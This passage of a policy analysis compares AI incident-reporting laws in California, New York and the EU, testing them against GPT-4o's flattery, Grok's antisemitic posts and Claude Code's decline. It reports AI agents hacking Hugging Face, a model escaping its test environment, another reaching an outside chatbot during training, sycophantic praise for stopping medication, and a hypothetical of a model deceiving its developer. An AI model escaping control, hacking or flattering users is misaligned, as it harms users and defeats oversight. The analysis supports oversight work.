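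California said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack seriously damaged confidence in OpenAI's testing, but nobody has reported an injury or losses close to $1 billion.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is still much shorter, at 72 hours compared with 15 days, and it starts earlier than California's, which runs from discovery. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the 72 hours start when a developer determines, or reasonably believes,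 that an incident has occurred.

The first report is brief in both California and New York. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists the same four items for New York. A developer could comply without mentioning the cause, the number of people affected or any planned fixes. PolicyRisk reports that New York's new office can make rules requiring follow-up reports after an incident. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require it.

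The EU's definition is wider. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models, must report such incidents "without undue delay". The act doesn't specify a number of days, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all signed its safety chapter. Signatories have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach,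 ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must also submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. This report is much closer to an engineer's postmortem than anything the American states require.

The code is less clear about how certain a company must be before it reports a serious incident. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting such incidents among the questions the code left open.

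### Three failures under the rules

None of these rules applied to the GPT-4o update of April 2025 or to Grok's antisemitic posts that July. The EU's duties began 25 days after the posts. California's law and the EU's duties were both in force when Claude Code's performance declined in spring 2026, but the Commission could not enforce the EU's duties until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The table shows the probable outcome of each case if all the rules had applied at the time.

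| | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Almost certainly outside | Possibly inside, if it seriously harmed somebody's health |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Outside | Uncertain; depends on the reading of "fundamental rights" |
| Claude Code's decline | Outside | Outside |

GPT-4o is the hardest case under California's law. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model, so GPT-4o may not be a frontier model as the law defines one. If it is, a death linked to the update would count only if it resulted from "loss of control", which the law doesn't define. On an ordinary reading, OpenAI never lost control of the model, because it could change the model's instructions or withdraw it at any time.

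Even if the flattery had led more than 50 people to harm themselves seriously, it would still not be a catastrophic risk. The model would also have to build weapons, commit crimes or evade control, and praising people for stopping their medication does not fall into any of these categories.

The EU's rules fit better because they include indirect harm, and the code counts harm to mental health. If OpenAI had learned that somebody needed hospital treatment after acting on the model's praise, it would probably have had 15 days to report it. But in April 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it might not have learned of such a case.

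For Grok, the question in Europe is whether a chatbot's hate speech breaches an obligation that protects fundamental rights, and if so, whose obligation it is. A regulator could argue that insulting Jews in public breaches such an obligation. xAI could reply that the EU AI Act refers only to breaches of specific legal duties, such as the ban on discrimination in employment, and that other laws cover offensive posts. Nobody has yet tested either reading.

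The Claude Code case clearly falls outside the EU's definition of a serious incident. Programmers lost time and money, but the code they got was mostly just worse. The case could have met the definition if bad code had, for example, shut down part of a power grid.

Shorter deadlines would not have sped up these explanations much either. OpenAI decided on 27 April 2025 that GPT-4o was misbehaving, then posted a short explanation two days later and a long one three days after that. xAI took about three days. Both companies were fast enough to meet California's deadline, and OpenAI's short post would also have met New York's. Anthropic took seven weeks to explain the Claude Code problem, but it spent most of that time establishing that anything was wrong, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten that delay. New York's "reasonably believes" standard could make the deadline start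 sooner, perhaps once enough credible complaints have come in.

California's law also requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. It's unclear whether the April update to GPT-4o would have counted, because the law leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts. The word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code almost certainly would not have counted. Even if the GPT-4o update had, OpenAI could have published a report without mentioning flattery, because the risk assessments in these reports concern catastrophes.

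### What the public would see

California's SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from the public records law, so the public cannot get them by asking the state. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that anonymises and combines the information. The first summary is due from January 2027, so no official count of incidents exists yet.

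Even when it arrives, the summary may tell readers little. If it lists one case of a model deceiving its developer without naming the company, customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will not know whose model it was. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor of New York's act lists wider access to incident reports among its advantages over California's law. But PolicyRisk says New York's yearly report is also anonymised and leaves out sensitive information.

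The EU does not require companies to publish incident reports either. So in all three places, a company could satisfy the regulator without telling its users anything. It could also publish a long blog post about an incident it had no legal duty to report.

California's rule against false statements is also narrow. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's claim that it had restored a "more balanced" GPT-4o was about neither. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

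The law protects only employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. A member of OpenAI's tone team who told a journalist about a flattering model would meet none of these conditions, although California's older whistleblower laws still apply.

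### Amendments and federal challenges

The attack on Hugging Face persuaded California that its threshold was too high. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to suggest changes, including a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters. The recommendations came out two months later. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, independent safety testing and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has not yet passed these proposals.

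OpenAI also asked California to add a duty to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This closely matches the Hugging Face attack but does not cover a chatbot that flatters its users, insults a minority or writes worse code. "Loss of control", in its usual sense, does not cover those failures either, so all three test cases would probably stay outside California's law even after these amendments.

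Illinois has also passed a law. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) says the state was the first to require outside safety auditors. An auditor could in principle check a company's account of a failure.

In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force plans to argue that such laws unconstitutionally interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise illegal. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

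The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against Colorado that could matter for incident reports. xAI sued the state in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, xAI argued, among other things, that the law's disclosure requirements compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. The department made a different argument, about equal treatment. If courts accepted xAI's argument, companies could try using it to challenge requirements to describe their own failures. But Colorado's law requires much more than the date and short statement of facts in an SB 53 incident report, so a ruling against it might not affect SB 53.

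### Attorneys general and the courts

State attorneys general can use older consumer-protection laws, which have no threshold of 50 victims. These laws generally forbid unfair or misleading business practices, whatever the technology, and give attorneys general the power to investigate.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general business law. The state had earlier said that its AI safety law did not require a report on the incident.

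According to California's complaint, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators about more than 80. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. If the numbers are right, OpenAI's voluntary publications covered at most a third of the incidents it knew about. Bonta also complained that the company had not provided detailed information on dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

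The complaint also adds detail about the September training run in which a model reached an outside chatbot, alleging that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems had detected the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour, and that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had found.

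A letter from an attorney general is weaker than a lawsuit, but it's faster. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They demanded that the company preserve all relevant documents and data, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announcement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The first demand may be the most useful, because companies delete many records on a schedule. The announcement describes the incident loosely, referring to a model that OpenAI "released" when the company had been testing it.

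In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, about sycophantic and delusional output. They asked the companies to notify users who had received harmful answers of this kind. Such notices would have filled one of the clearest gaps in the GPT-4o case, in which OpenAI did not describe sending any direct message to the people it had misled. However, the letter was a request, so a company would not break the law simply by declining it.

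State attorneys general can do most when the output itself is illegal. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta ordered xAI to stop Grok from creating sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. He could base part of that demand on criminal law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Grok's praise of Hitler six months earlier was mostly lawful speech in the United States, so he would have had a much weaker legal basis for a similar order.

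Private lawsuits can also bring out documents. The families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o can ask a court for test results, launch approvals and staff messages, which is more than any of the incident laws would give a regulator. The public may still not see them, because judges often seal commercially sensitive files and many cases settle before trial. Lawsuits also depend on serious harm to identifiable people. A programmer who lost a few days to problems with Claude Code has little reason to sue, so a lawsuit is unlikely to reveal Anthropic's tests of medium effort.

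### Voluntary alerts and databases

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, according to The Next Web, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, so a signer could send an alert six months late without breaking the agreement. An alert could still help another developer if it arrived before that developer made the same mistake. For example, OpenAI's finding that a new reward signal can produce flattery would interest anyone who trains chatbots.

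Public incident databases accept reports from people outside the companies, so they don't depend on a developer's consent. They can record failures that no company has explained, and they let readers search for similar cases. But developers have no duty to correct or complete the entries.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state. The state must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. These reports are confidential, so a user with good evidence would reach more people by posting it on GitHub, as Laurenzo did.

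### Should companies have to publish?

Supporters of compulsory reports argue that, under a voluntary system, a company that explains a failure in detail invites criticism and lawsuits, while a competitor that keeps quiet avoids both. Anthropic made a related argument when it supported SB 53 in 2025, saying that companies might otherwise have an incentive to put growth ahead of safety and transparency, according to *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned and the law draws on, also recommended reporting adverse events.

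Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting because it separates learning about safety from assigning blame. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator and cannot punish anyone. NASA removes names before sharing a report. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident.

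The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Federal law bars the use of its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

SB 53 keeps reports of disasters confidential, whereas aviation gives confidentiality to reports of near misses and investigates disasters in public. Under an aviation-style system for AI, companies could report small faults in confidence, and an independent body would publish an account of the serious ones. The comparison has limits, since a developer can easily hide a drop in quality, while an airline can't hide a crash. Pilots also have a stronger personal interest in the safety of their aircraft than engineers have in the safety of the chatbots they tune.

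Critics expect that a legal duty to report would make companies write defensively. Lawyers would edit every sentence, and companies might stop making frank admissions like OpenAI's that its launch decision was wrong. Aviation rules address this problem by limiting how others can use the report. The European Commission has moved a little in this direction by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether that will hold in practice. But if a report on GPT-4o could never count against OpenAI, managers who had overruled their testers would have less to fear from doing it again. A narrower protection, used in American aviation law, bars only the investigator's conclusions from court and leaves the underlying messages and test results available to anyone who sues.

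Regulators might also receive too many trivial reports. OpenAI alone was sorting through more than 100 complaints a day about Codex in October 2025. The risk depends on how a rule defines an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that did or could have caused harm, which would cover almost any fault. A rule limited to updates that a company withdraws would be manageable. If ten developers each withdrew one update a month, the regulator would receive 120 reports a year.

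Such a rule would give companies a reason not to withdraw a bad update. A second trigger, such as a fault that affects more than a set share of users for more than a day, would reduce that incentive. Sorting reports is an old problem with workable solutions. NASA, for example, receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, and its analysts examine only some of them in depth. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Marta Ziosi and twelve others wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make.

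Industry groups also objected to the paperwork. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, complained that SB 53 made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". OpenAI warned that the law could become the AI equivalent of California's environmental review act, which critics blame for delaying home construction by years. One of those risks stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when a model broke out of its test environment, and by August OpenAI was asking for a stronger law. The trade association's complaint is a better argument for wider reporting than against it, because chatbot flattery causes actual harm and SB 53 does not cover it.

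The last objection is that publishing details could help attackers. The legislature gave this as a reason for secrecy, finding that incident reports might contain information that could threaten public safety. Some reports would contain such information, but none of the three test cases involved an attack whose details needed to be kept secret.

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the safety documents they must publish, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Lawmakers could extend this more careful method to incident reports. Someone outside the company would then need to compare the published and full versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.
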